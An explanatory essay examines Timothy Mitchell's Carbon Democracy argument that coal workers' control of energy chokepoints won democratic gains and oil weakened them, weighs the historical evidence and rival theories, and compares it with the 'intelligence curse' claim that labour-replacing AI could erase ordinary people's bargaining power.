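# Timothy Mitchell's Carbon Democracy and the argument that AI could end workers' leverage

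## What did Mitchell argue about coal, oil and democracy?

*Carbon Democracy* (2011), a book by Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist at Columbia University, is about how coal and oil helped make modern democracy possible and also limited it. Its best-known claim is that in the decades around 1900, coal miners and the railwaymen and dockers who moved coal could cut off an industrial country's energy, and used this power to win votes, union rights and social insurance. Oil needed fewer workers and travelled by routes that strikers found harder to block, so the move from coal to oil weakened them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar argument about work in general. They argue that if production no longer needs most people, most people can no longer win anything by refusing to work. How far Mitchell's argument about fuel applies to other work depends on what, in his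 account, made a refusal to work effective.

Leverage means the power to win concessions by harming the other side's interests, here mainly by refusing to work. Mitchell first made his argument about workers' leverage in a 2009 article, *Carbon democracy*, in the journal *Economy and Society*, then expanded it into the book's first chapter, "Machines of Democracy". He opens the book by disagreeing with scholars who blame oil money for dictatorship in oil-exporting states, and most of the later chapters deal with Middle Eastern oil, but Chapter 1 is mainly about the industrial countries that burned the fuel.

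In his Introduction, Mitchell gives "democracy" two possible meanings. It can be a way of making effective claims for a more equal common life, or a way of governing people in which their consent serves to limit such claims. His argument about coal is mostly about the first meaning, so wages, hours and pensions matter to it as well as elections. A country could in principle keep its elections while its workers lost the power to press for anything else. When the book came out, Mitchell told Columbia News, "Having a vote is not enough", and said that the ability to make leaders act counts for more.

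### Coal

For most of history people drew their energy from crops, animals, wood, wind and water, all spread thinly over the land. Much of the population produced and carried this energy, each person in small amounts, and no group of them could have stopped enough of it to matter. But by the 1840s, according to figures Mitchell uses, British coal supplied as much energy as forests covering twice the country's area. Coal in Britain and its rivals came from a small number of rich fields in central and northern England and south Wales, in a belt from northern France through Belgium to the Ruhr and Upper Silesia, and in the Appalachians in North America.

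Most industrial regions grew up on or beside these fields. Railways and waterways carried the coal from the pit to ports, cities, factories and power stations, so a very large flow of energy ran through a few narrow channels. The coal system had several chokepoints, narrow points where a stoppage would halt much of what depended on them. It needed a great many workers at these points to cut the coal, lift it, work the switches, drive the locomotives, load the ships and stoke the boilers.

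The miners among these workers had unusual control over their work. Under the traditional "room-and-pillar" method, two men worked their own chamber of the seam and left walls of coal standing to hold up the roof. They generally decided where to cut and how much to leave. Mitchell takes this point from Carter Goodrich's 1925 study *The Miner's Freedom*, which traced the miners' independence to the layout of the mine rather than the remoteness of mining villages. When owners tried to mechanise the work, lengthen the day or cut pay rates, miners fought to keep that control.

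Coal miners struck often. In the United States in 1881–86, the strike rate per 1,000 employees was 134 in coal mining and 72 across all industries. The rates were 241 and 73.3 in the next period, 215 and 66.4 in the one after, and 208 and 86.9 in 1901–05. Mitchell describes the coal rate as about three times the average, which is right for the middle years and a little high for the beginning and end. Coal strikes also lasted much longer than others.

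Frequent strikes are evidence of militancy but not of leverage, since a group might strike constantly because it keeps losing. The chapter centres on Mitchell's explanation of why miners sometimes won. He argues that coal gave them what people had lacked, "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen". The same flow of fuel tied the chamber underground to every factory, office and home that ran on steam or electricity, so a miner who stopped work caused trouble for people who had never seen a mine. This explanation goes against a familiar story in which industrial life taught workers to think of themselves as a class, and this new political consciousness then produced democracy. Mitchell objects that the story implies too few people had previously wanted a less precarious life, when there had been no such shortage.

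Two cases from outside the industrial core help to show that, in Mitchell's explanation, coal workers' power depended on the connection between coal and local industry. Coal workers also struck repeatedly at Zonguldak, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, and in April 1882 the coal heavers struck at Port Said in Egypt, then the world's largest coaling station. They handled the same fuel as workers in northern Europe and had grievances too. But no large industrial centres in their own countries depended on that coal, so Mitchell says their strikes could not paralyse a local energy system or gain the political force of strikes in northern Europe.

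Coal miners' power was visible in Europe by 1890. A wave of German coal strikes the year before had shocked the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, into dropping Bismarck's hard line on social policy and backing labour reform. In March 1890 he opened an international conference in Berlin on working conditions. On the same day, the coal miners of England and Wales began a strike that the *New York Times* called by far the biggest in the history of organised labour. The strike involved 260,000 men, women and children, and the large factories of northern England were about to run out of coal.

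Workers also had subtler methods. In Glasgow in 1889, employers brought in strike-breakers and forced striking dockers back to work. The dockers then worked as slowly and clumsily as the unskilled men who had replaced them, and after three days they got their pay rise. French railwaymen and miners took up the tactic, and Émile Pouget's 1909 book gave it a popular name, *le sabotage*. Mitchell uses the word in this older sense, to mean slowing or interrupting a critical process, with or without destroying anything. He thinks sabotage became more effective in this period because machines concentrated so much power in one place. One man could disable a steam locomotive that could deliver about three megawatts, some thirty times the power of the first reciprocating steam engines.

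Workers' largest weapon was the general strike, a stoppage across many industries at once, often with political demands. Friedrich Engels had dismissed the idea in 1873, arguing that workers lacked the organisation to carry one out and that if they ever acquired it, they would already be strong enough to take over the state. Mitchell answers that the railways and the coal they carried provided much of the connection between workers that Engels thought required a political organisation. A stoppage in the pits spread easily to the railways, docks and ships because they all depended on coal. British miners, railwaymen and transport workers organised three great national strikes in 1911–12, then formalised their cooperation as the Triple Alliance on the eve of the First World War. Winston Churchill, as home secretary, called the general strike "a factor which must be dealt with". In a 1918 report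 published by the Rockefeller Foundation in the United States, William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, warned that a sudden halt in the mines and railways would paralyse the nation "more effectively than any blockade in time of war".

Mitchell credits this power with gains that workers in the industrial countries made between the 1880s and the interwar years. They won or extended the right to vote and, more important in his view, the right to form unions and political organisations and to strike. Mass parties took office, in most cases for the first time. Workers also gained the eight-hour day, along with public pensions and insurance against accidents, sickness and unemployment.

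He sees these victories as mixed. Employers often supported limited reforms because healthier workers protested less. King responded to the strikes with the company union, which let workers negotiate over pay and conditions while the firm kept independent unions out. Where workers threatened more radical change, as in Germany and Austria between the wars, industrialists backed the destruction of parliament. The gains also had a colonial side, since the coal economy needed cotton and sugar from overseas, and the people who grew them had no comparable control over the flow of energy.

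### Oil

Oil first changed the work of supplying energy. It comes to the surface under the pressure of trapped water or gas, sometimes with the help of pumps, so producing a given amount of energy takes fewer people than with coal. They work above ground, where managers can watch them. Because oil is a liquid, pipelines and pumping stations can move it without the gangs of loaders, drivers and signalmen that coal required, and ships that burn it need no stokers.

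Some of this was deliberate from the start. Drillers in Pennsylvania introduced pipelines in the 1860s to avoid the wage demands of teamsters, who hauled barrels to the railway in horse-drawn wagons. Pipelines could still be sabotaged. Revolutionaries in the Russian Empire repeatedly punctured one in 1905, but the British consul at the Black Sea port of Batumi expected the company to have it working again soon.

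Coal is also heavy and awkward to ship by sea, and over the twentieth century only about 15 per cent of it crossed a national border. From the 1920s, between 60 and 80 per cent of oil did. Tankers often left port without a final destination and received one on the way, depending on where demand was highest. Their owners could register them in Panama or under another "flag of convenience" and so escape the labour laws that coal and rail workers had helped to win.

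These differences gave the two networks different shapes. Mitchell describes the coal network as "dendritic", or tree-like, with branches at each end and a single main channel between them. Oil more often moved through a network like an electricity grid, where several paths connect any two points and the flow can switch from one to another.

A strike at one point could disrupt a coal network more than an oil network. Suppose that forty pits send their coal by rail through one junction to a city, where it supplies a power station, steelworks and port. If a few hundred railwaymen at the junction stop work, the pits can still produce coal, but none of it reaches the city, which shuts down once its stockpiles run out. Now suppose that the dockers at one oil terminal in the Persian Gulf walk out. Tankers heading there are redirected to another port, perhaps in another country, and the refinery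 gets its oil late and pays somewhat more. To do as much damage as the railwaymen, the dockers would need to coordinate a strike across several ports, under different governments and probably in different languages.

On this account, a group's leverage depends on how much of the supply cannot be rerouted around it, which may be much less than the amount it normally handles. Rerouting also requires somebody else to have spare oil, and often somebody did, because the oil companies were themselves holding back supply. Mitchell (2023), in *A System of Sabotage*, an excerpt from the book, explains that cheap oil from anywhere could ruin a producer's prices everywhere, so the large firms used cartels, quotas and slow development of new fields to keep oil scarce. He follows the economist Thorstein Veblen in calling this sabotage too. With oil, the companies were better placed than workers to use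 the power that workers had discovered under coal, which came from interrupting the flow of energy.

Oil still had chokepoints, and Mitchell's 2009 article describes one at the K3 pumping station in Iraq, where the pipeline from the Kirkuk field split into branches to Haifa and Tripoli. Iraqi communists concentrated their organising there for that reason, and during the uprising of 1948 the oil workers shut the station down for two weeks. The company surrounded it with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food. The strikers set out to march the 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah. K3 was as good a chokepoint as any rail junction, but a small workforce in the desert could not hold it. The shape of the network therefore only partly explains how much power workers had. Mitchell allows for this by writing that oil networks "often" had the properties of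 a grid.

### The Marshall Plan

Mitchell argues that Western Europe moved from coal to oil partly for political reasons. After the Second World War, miners in France, Germany and Britain were again leading campaigns for better pay and a different distribution of wealth. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that began in 1948, gave governments a way to resist them. In Mitchell's account, the plan promoted American methods of managing labour. It also pushed European countries to integrate their coal industries, which cut the number of miners and made it easier to import coal during a strike. Finally, it helped pay for a conversion to oil, and "an important goal" of that conversion was to weaken the miners permanently. Oil supplied 10 per cent of Western Europe's energy in 1948 and almost a third by 1960.

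Western Europe clearly moved towards oil, but American money seems to have played a smaller part than Mitchell suggests. He calls oil the largest single use of Marshall Plan funds, at over 10 per cent. Groß, Melsted and Chachereau, in *Creating the Conditions for Western European Petroculture* (2023), also give a share of about 10 per cent, or 1.2 billion dollars, but they rank oil below food, feed and fertilisers and below machines and vehicles. They calculate that the aid paid for about a quarter of the oil that the recipient countries imported between April 1948 and December 1951. Mitchell gives a figure of more than half, but he counts only the oil that American companies supplied. He also reports that direct aid for refineries was only 24 million dollars, while the planned European expansion was to cost around a billion.

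Groß and colleagues also report that Western Europe's oil consumption more than tripled between 1948 and 1958, from the equivalent of 58 million tons of coal to 203 million. Coal consumption rose as well, from 443 million tons to 509 million, and fell only afterwards. So in the first decade, the new oil mostly added to coal rather than replacing it. It met demand that miners would otherwise have had to meet, which presumably reduced their leverage, but a national coal strike in 1955 would still have done serious damage.

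It is harder to establish why American planners promoted the conversion to oil. Mitchell's evidence includes the diaries of James Forrestal, the American secretary of defense, and the work of the historian David Painter. In the 2009 article he wrote that the planners had come up with the conversion as a "new mechanism to defeat the coal-miners". A few lines later, and again in the book, he says more cautiously that the need to undermine the miners justified the diversion of steel and money "in part". The Wilson Quarterly's *Oil for Containment* (2009), a summary of one of Painter's articles, gives other reasons. Europe was very short of the dollars it needed to pay for oil, and Washington feared that hardship would strengthen communist parties and push governments towards Soviet energy. These motives overlap with Mitchell's, since communists led the French union movement and the miners played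 a leading part in it. Weakening the miners seems to have been one aim among several, and its weight is uncertain, though the effect on their leverage would have been the same whatever the motive.

### Baku, and what Mitchell does not claim

In the Introduction to *Carbon Democracy*, Mitchell denies that political outcomes can be traced back to a fuel, as though its powers passed unchanged from the coalface to the people who control the state. People had to build the railways, form the alliances and choose the moment to strike, and their opponents could answer with troops, concessions or a pipeline. His 2009 article also ends by saying that he is offering no general theory of democracy. Readers still often take the book to say that coal produces democracy and oil destroys it. Carbon Critique's *A conversation with Timothy Mitchell*, the web page for a podcast interview, describes political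 systems as "constrained and determined" by carbon energy, though Mitchell rejects the word "determined" in the Introduction.

Mitchell describes oil workers in Baku, in what is now Azerbaijan, who had the leverage that oil workers supposedly lack. For a short time at the start of the twentieth century, the Baku fields produced more than half the world's petroleum. A strike there in July 1903 spread along the railway to Tiflis and Batumi and then across southern Russia, becoming the country's first general strike. A second Baku strike, in December 1904, launched the Revolution of 1905. The strikers won the first labour contract in Russian history, with a nine-hour day, sick pay and elected factory representatives.

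Mitchell calls Baku an exception, and he explains it with the same mechanism. Over a hundred firms pumped oil within about twelve square miles, and over a hundred refineries stood nearby on the Caspian coast, so the workforce was large and close together. The oil was heavy and suited to steam boilers. By 1890 almost all Russian trains outside Siberia and the Donets coal region ran on it, and over the following decade oil supplied about 41 per cent of the country's commercial energy. Baku's oil was therefore used much as coal was elsewhere, and its network resembled coal's. In Austrian Galicia, oil went mainly into lamps, and the field had poor transport links to its main markets. When workers there struck in 1904 for an eight-hour day, the large foreign companies waited them out while Austrian infantry guarded the pumps.

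Baku also shows how workers' leverage can fail even where the energy network supports it. In September 1905 the Black Hundreds, an ultranationalist movement that the imperial government had unleashed, set fire to the oilfields and armed Muslim Azeris against Christian Armenians. The violence killed thousands and ended the workers' revolutionary demands.

Mitchell never lists his premises, so the list below is a rough reconstruction from the chapter. He hardly discusses the third, though he relies on it and the Glasgow dockers had learned its importance.

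1. An industrial economy that ran on coal needed a continuous supply of it, and the supply passed through a few chokepoints.
2. Large numbers of workers at those points kept the supply moving and could stop it by refusing to work.
3. Employers and governments could not easily replace these workers or send the coal another way.
4. Working people already had demands. They had lacked a means of forcing anyone to meet them.
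5. By strikes and sabotage, and at times by general strikes, workers imposed costs high enough to win votes, union rights, shorter hours and social insurance.
6. Oil needs fewer workers for the same energy, keeps them under closer supervision and can usually travel round a stoppage.
7. After 1945 governments and companies moved Western Europe from coal towards oil, partly in order to weaken the miners. (The conclusion needs the move but not the motive.)
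8. Workers therefore lost much of their leverage over the supply of energy, and with it a large part of their power to make democratic claims effective.

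## How well does the history support Mitchell?

Mitchell's premises about coal's place in the economy are the easiest to accept. *Coal Mining*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, puts coal's share of British energy at 95 per cent and the number of miners before the First World War at more than a million, a tenth of the country's male workers. It is harder to show that miners turned this position into political gains. The expansion of the vote is a good place to start because its dates are clear.

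### Did coal strikes win the vote?

Belgium is probably Mitchell's best case, since it was small, heavily industrial and rich in coal. In 1893 strikes and protests pushed its parliament into a compromise. According to Canon van Vlaanderen, a Flemish history site, all men over 25 got a vote, but men who were married, paid taxes or had studied got two or three, so the elite stayed in power. In 1902 the coal miners led another general strike, this time for equal votes. Mitchell describes the debate it set off among European socialists but does not mention that the strike failed. The civic guard shot demonstrators dead in Leuven, parliament refused to concede and the socialists called the strike off. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Belgian socialists general strike for universal suffrage, 1913* records that a third strike, in 1913, lasted two weeks and won only a commission of inquiry.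 Belgium adopted one man, one vote in 1919, which Canon van Vlaanderen attributes to the four years that workers had spent at the front and the fear of revolution across Europe.

Belgium's pits and railways changed little between 1893 and 1913. They may explain why workers could stop the country each time they went on strike, but not why the workers won something in 1893 and nothing in 1902.

In other countries the vote often came before the great coal strikes. France's electorate grew from 300,000 to 9.3 million after the 1848 revolution, according to *Global Struggle for Suffrage Expansion*, and Napoleon III soon used referendums of these new voters to make himself emperor. Bismarck gave German men over 25 the vote in 1867 and 1871, well before the strikes of 1889. But Prussia, which contained the Ruhr coalfield, weighted votes in its own elections by the tax a man paid. It kept that system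 through very large Ruhr strikes in 1889, 1905 and 1912, and gave it up only in the revolution of November 1918. Britain's 1884 reform, which enfranchised many miners, came six years before the strike of 1890. Its 1918 reform, which gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, came at the end of a world war.

Some countries also widened the vote with almost no coal of their own. Denmark's king promised a broader franchise in March 1848 and signed the new constitution in June 1849. Norway had given the vote to nearly all men by 1898. South Africa, by contrast, ran on coal but denied most of its miners the vote until 1994.

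Mitchell has a fair answer to part of this objection, because the vote was never the gain he valued most. The German parliament of 1871 could not dismiss a government, so the right to vote for it gave people less power than it might seem. Coal strikes also won some of the other gains he lists. In 1912 about a million British miners went on strike, and within weeks Parliament passed a law giving them a minimum wage.

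Mitchell also cites the British general strike of 1926 as a sign of workers' power to shut down the energy system, but that strike collapsed after nine days. The miners held out for months, then went back to longer hours and lower pay. In his 2009 article Mitchell concedes that such strikes "were not always successful", but argues that owners' new sense of vulnerability still helped push them towards accepting welfare and universal suffrage. That is plausible, but it brings his claim much closer to the rival theory that elites make such concessions out of fear.

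### Rival explanations

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when they fear revolution. A rich minority can promise higher wages or benefits in a crisis, but it can withdraw them once it has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes the promise believable. On this theory, reforms should follow revolutionary scares, whether or not a country has coal.

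Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938. Because the domestic threat of revolution is hard to measure, they counted revolutionary events in other European countries, in some versions giving more weight to nearby ones. In their main sample of 12 Western European countries, each extra event was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform that year. Dropping the years after 1913 made almost no difference. They cannot rule out a hidden cause that made countries both more likely to reform and more exposed to foreign revolutions, but they calculate that, to explain the result, it would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as everything they controlled for. The decline of agriculture, their measure of industrialisation,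 had little clear effect.

A 2007 study by Kim comes closest to a statistical test of Mitchell's own claim. Kim found that strikes and franchise reforms tended to occur together in 12 Western European countries from 1880. Aidt and Jensen report that this correlation does not hold once the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries, or for shocks that hit all of them at once, such as the end of the First World War, which brought both strikes and reforms almost everywhere. This is evidence against Mitchell, but it is not decisive, because Kim's data cover strikes in general rather than coal strikes, and a strong enough threat can win a concession without a strike.

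The two theories also overlap, because after about 1880 the general strike was often what made revolution frightening. Finland's reform followed the Russian Revolution of 1905, which the oil workers of Baku had helped to start, so workers with a hold over one country's energy may have helped people in another to win the vote. But Aidt and Jensen also find that revolutions came before nearly all the reforms of the 1820, 1830 and 1848 waves, when miners had no hold over any national economy. Governments could fear crowds in the capital as well as a cut in the fuel supply.

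Neither theory explains much about votes for women. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, found, using worldwide data, that revolutionary threats led to poorer classes getting the vote, whereas women's suffrage seems to have followed from electoral calculation. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, reaches a similar conclusion about the countries where women gained the vote gradually, after some men. Politicians there backed the reform when they faced real competition and expected women to support their party. Mitchell says that women's movements forced the change, sometimes with socialist help, but he does not connect it to coal.

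War is another possible explanation for the reforms. If governments trade votes for soldiers, reforms should cluster in wartime and in countries with conscription. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues find in *Martial origins of democracy* that conscription made suffrage extensions more likely, but only during wars. Aidt and Jensen estimate that being at war immediately widened the franchise by three to four percentage points, but they find no clear effect on when major reforms happened. The war explanation fits Britain in 1918 and Belgium in 1919, but not the Netherlands, which reformed in 1917 while neutral. In Mitchell's account, the war made everyone more aware of how much depended on miners and railway workers, because governments took over the mines and railways and excused some of the workers from the army. He adds that coal helped make the war so long and destructive, and that the war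 then broke up the old political order. The effects of coal and war are therefore hard to separate in 1918, and the same reforms could support a theory based on either.

The last rival explanation credits democracy to the organised working class as a whole. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), the sociologists Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argue that industrial growth enlarged the working class and made it easier to organise, while weakening landowners who relied on cheap labour. Workers seldom won alone and needed allies in the middle class or among farmers. If they are right, democracy should depend on unions, parties and alliances, regardless of which fuel a country burns. This fits Scandinavia better than Mitchell's account does.

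Two of Mitchell's critics argue that he neglects workers' political consciousness. The geographer Labban, in his *Book Review* for the journal *Antipode*, complains that Mitchell leaves out the parties and newspapers that spread political ideas. He also thinks Mitchell misreads the revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg, who thought the most lasting result of a mass strike was the strikers' political education. Vettese (2022), in *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4*, admires the book but describes it as an attempt at working-class history without capital or class consciousness.

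Mitchell's point that people had never lacked demands doesn't address how well workers were organised. In April 1921 British mine owners locked out the miners, and the miners' partners in the Triple Alliance, the railway and transport unions, called off a promised sympathy strike at the last moment. Coal still connected the pits to the railways as it had in 1912, but the miners lost because their allies stayed at work.

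### Did oil weaken labour?

If the move to oil weakened workers, their gains should have slowed as oil spread. By the early 1970s, oil supplied more than half of Western Europe's energy. Yet during oil's rise, unions in most of the region kept or gained members, and social spending roughly doubled as a share of national income between 1960 and 1980. British union membership peaked in 1979, at over 13 million.

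Mitchell would say that workers had by then settled for less. After the war, pay rises came to depend on higher productivity and closer supervision, and unions dropped their demands for a share in running industry. His American example is the refinery strike of 1945, which began at a Standard Oil plant in Michigan and closed most of the country's refineries. The government put the refineries under military control, then made the companies accept national unions, but only to bargain over pay and conditions.

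This has some merit, but it makes the argument hard to test. Labban objects that Mitchell's two meanings of democracy, making claims and managing people by consent, let him associate the first with coal and the second with oil. If a pension from 1910 counts as a victory for workers and a bigger pension from 1965 counts as a way of managing them, no welfare figures could count against his argument.

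Another possible reply is that miners kept much of their leverage long after oil arrived, because coal still generated most of the electricity in countries such as Britain. Three British strikes bear this out:

- In January 1972 the miners struck for higher pay. Pickets blocked power stations and a large coke depot in Birmingham, and railwaymen refused to move coal. The government declared a state of emergency, cut power to homes and factories by rota, and after seven weeks conceded a large rise.
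- In the winter of 1973–74 the miners banned overtime and then struck, just as Arab producers were cutting oil supplies. The government put much of industry on a three-day week and called an election, which it lost. Its successor settled with the miners.
- In March 1984 the miners struck against pit closures and stayed out for a year. The government had built up coal stocks at the power stations, which also burned far more oil than usual, and lorries carried coal that railwaymen would not. Most Nottinghamshire miners kept working. The lights stayed on and the strike failed.

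These strikes are good evidence for Mitchell's mechanism, especially the premise that coal was hard to replace. The miners were strongest when oil was scarce and weakest when the government had oil and stockpiles. Vettese credits Mitchell with seeing how changes in Britain's energy system had strengthened the government by the 1980s. But the dates fit Mitchell's larger story less well, because miners could still help bring down a government a quarter of a century after the Marshall Plan. Oil also doesn't fully explain the miners' defeat in the strike of 1984, which was weakened by the split in Nottinghamshire and by starting just as winter demand was ending.

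Oil workers have sometimes had great power. In the autumn of 1978, strikes in Iran's oilfields and refineries cut output from more than five million barrels a day to a fraction of that, and by the end of December exports had stopped. The Shah left the country in January. Foreign buyers found oil elsewhere, though at a much higher price, so in that sense the world's supply did behave like Mitchell's grid. The Iranian state had no such alternative, because its income came from those particular wells. A flexible network protects buyers much better than it protects a government that depends on selling oil. Although the strikes helped end the Shah's dictatorship, the revolution did not produce a democracy.

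Labban accuses Mitchell of choosing his oil strikes selectively, pointing out that the book plays down the American strike of 1945–46 and ignores the Mexican strikes that led to the nationalisation of the country's oil in 1938. The 2009 article lists the Mexican strike of 1937 among "decisive" actions by oil workers, but does not examine it. Labban also asks why, if oil networks are so hard to disrupt, companies and governments could disrupt them when workers could not. The likeliest answer is that they had police and soldiers. Oil's physical properties had little to do with the defeat of the 1956 general strike by Saudi oil workers, who demanded a constitution and the right to form unions. The American-owned company Aramco identified the leaders to the security forces, who imprisoned or deported them.

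### Was weakening the miners a real aim?

Mitchell bases his claim that American planners wanted to undermine Europe's miners partly on James Forrestal's diary entry for 6 January 1948. But the passage he quotes from that entry in his 2009 article is about America's own oil supply. In it, Forrestal and the president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum discuss how, without Middle Eastern oil, American carmakers would have to design a four-cylinder car within five years.

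Mitchell's other evidence is mixed. He quotes the French politician Pierre Mendès-France, who said that the Communists were "rendering us a great service" because fear of them brought in American money. People asking for aid therefore had a reason to stress the danger from communist miners, and they may have promised that oil would weaken the miners as much to win aid as because they wanted that result. Mitchell also reports that the Marshall Plan's administrators had Middle Eastern oil sold in Europe at the higher price of American oil, to protect producers and company profits. He admits that this would have made it difficult to switch from coal if aid dollars had not paid for the oil. If the planners' main aim had been to break the miners' power, they would presumably have set a low price for oil.

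When oil became cheap in the late 1950s, West Germany and Britain taxed fuel oil, in part to protect their coal industries. Price and supply seem enough to explain most of the move from coal to oil, though a labour motive is not far-fetched. The historian Andreas Malm makes a similar case about an earlier change of fuel in *Fossil Capital*. *Five theses on sabotage in the shadow of fossil capital* summarises his argument: British cotton manufacturers moved from water to coal in the 1820s and 1830s, although water was cheaper, because steam let them build in towns where workers were plentiful and easier to replace. If Malm is right, employers first adopted coal partly to weaken labour, and did not intend the leverage it later gave workers.

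### Which premises stand?

Many of the book's admirers value its method more than its labour history. Johnson (2022), in *Unfinished Business*, praises it for bringing politics back to material things, and asks what chokepoints remain in an age of surface mines and mile-long coal trains. Eslava, Natarajan and Parfitt (2013), in *(Post)Revolutionary Interlinkages*, also view the book favourably, but report that participants at a seminar on it criticised it for neglecting materials other than coal and oil.

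The history supports Mitchell's premises that coal passed through chokepoints, that many workers were needed at them, and that oil needs fewer workers. His premise that employers and governments could not replace coal or its workers was true in 1912 and 1972 but false in 1984, roughly as his mechanism predicts. Three of his other claims look weaker. Coal strikes helped to win the vote in a few places, but fear of revolution explains far more of the dates when countries extended it. Western European workers kept their unions and welfare states for at least thirty years as oil spread, and when unions did decline in the 1980s, factory closures, unemployment and new laws were also weakening them. There is little evidence that the switch to oil was meant to weaken the miners.

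The claim that coal workers' leverage won union rights, shorter hours and social insurance remains largely untested. A proper test would rank countries by how much of their energy strikers could cut off, then check whether the most exposed countries made these concessions sooner. Germany seems to count against Mitchell, since Bismarck introduced health insurance in 1883 and accident insurance in 1884, before the coal strikes of 1889 that shocked the Kaiser.

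## How does the "intelligence curse" differ from Mitchell's argument?

In April 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that compares advanced AI with oil. They argue that ordinary people will lose their bargaining power once governments and companies can earn their income from AI instead of from people's work. Their argument resembles Mitchell's argument about oil, but they base it on research into how oil money affects the governments that receive it. Mitchell opened *Carbon Democracy* by criticising that research.

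### Rents and the resource curse

Economists use "rent" to mean income from controlling a scarce resource, beyond what it costs to produce. If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to bring to market, including a normal profit, and sells for 70, the other 60 dollars are rent. A rentier state gets its revenue mainly from resource rents rather than from taxing its people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) traces the modern use of "rentier state" to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hussein Mahdavy. The "resource curse", a phrase from the 1990s, is the claim that resource wealth tends to make countries poorer, worse governed or less democratic. A country can have one of these problems without the others. Kuwait, for example, is rich but not very democratic.

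Scholars have suggested several ways rents could hold back democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support with jobs and benefits, or pay for more police and soldiers. In his 2009 article, Mitchell objects that all these explanations start after the oil has turned into government revenue. He complains that writers on the rentier state say little about how people produce, move and use oil, and so look for the causes of dictatorship only inside the exporting country.

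Mitchell's account of Syria shows what this approach can miss. In the late 1940s American companies wanted to run a pipeline from Saudi Arabia across Syria to the Mediterranean, but the Syrian parliament refused to ratify the terms. According to Mitchell, the companies had the CIA organise a coup, and the new military government suspended parliament and completed the agreement. Syria was not yet exporting oil, so someone studying oil revenues would not connect the coup with oil.

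Mitchell's criticism is partly unfair. Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, which Ross says Middle East specialists widely accept, requires that only a few people take part in generating the rent. Ross also considers the theory that economic development normally gives workers specialised skills that increase their bargaining power against elites, while growth based on oil may not. These scholars knew that oil production needs few workers. They paid much less attention to whether those few could stop the flow of oil, although Mitchell names some exceptions, such as Fernando Coronil's work on Venezuela.

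### Drago and Laine's argument

Drago and Laine are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful actors, such as states and large companies, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or by revolt.
2. In most modern economies, income depends on people's work. Governments therefore gain by paying for schools, roads and courts, and companies gain by treating skilled employees well.
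3. Labor-replacing AI, which does a job in place of a worker, will eventually do almost all work better and more cheaply than people can.
4. A few companies and states will control this AI, and their income from it will replace their income from people.
5. Powerful actors will then get no return from educating, employing or supporting people, so they will stop doing it.
6. People without an income will have little power to demand anything.

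"The Intelligence Curse" predicts a worse curse than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs officials and soldiers. AI would keep improving and could replace those officials and soldiers too.

Drago and Laine also offer a way to tell when the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent from oil. They say people should worry when other countries' revenues start to resemble these. But Norway and Congo are almost the same on this measure, even though their citizens' lives are very different, so the test would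 not be much use by itself.

### Being useful and being able to stop things

Drago and Laine's argument depends mainly on how much rulers gain from people's work, whereas Mitchell's depends on how much people can stop by refusing to do it. These usually go together, but either can be large when the other is small. Drago and Laine sometimes don't distinguish them. In their essay on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse*, they say citizens have bargaining power because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people".

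In one hypothetical country, the government raises nearly all its revenue from income tax, and people work in thousands of small firms that make similar goods. A strike at one firm usually fails because its customers can buy from another. The government still gains from good schools, because better-educated people earn more and pay more tax. In another country, the government taxes nobody and gets all its revenue from a single copper mine, whose ore all leaves through one port. This government gains no revenue from educating most of the population, but 500 dockers could cut off its income in a morning by going on strike.

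Drago and Laine's argument predicts decent schools in the first country and neglect in the second. Mitchell's predicts that the dockers in the second country could win concessions, at least if the government could not replace them or send in the army. Those concessions might go only to dockers, though, because only the workers at the chokepoint have leverage, whereas a government that depends on income tax has a reason to invest in everyone it can tax. Other people benefit from the dockers' leverage only if the dockers make demands on their behalf, as coal miners sometimes did for others.

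This difference also explains why Drago and Laine can write that AGI looks more like "coal or oil" than like the plow, the steam engine or the computer. Their reasons are that it needs a great deal of capital, a few players will control it and its owners will not need people for revenue. The pairing is odd next to Mitchell's argument, in which coal and oil had nearly opposite effects on workers. Coal also needed a lot of capital, and in places a few owners controlled it, but it needed huge numbers of miners and railwaymen. If AI were like coal in this respect, workers would have more leverage, and Drago and Laine's conclusion would not follow.

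### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the political part of the resource curse with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10, then checked whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the earlier score, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. Oil and other minerals both had a clear negative effect on democracy. Kuwait's fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of its GDP, and Ross estimated that this would lower its score by about 1.6 points over five years, compared with a similar country that exported no fuel.

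However, Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times. Oil states might therefore be less democratic because of something else they have in common, such as their colonial history.

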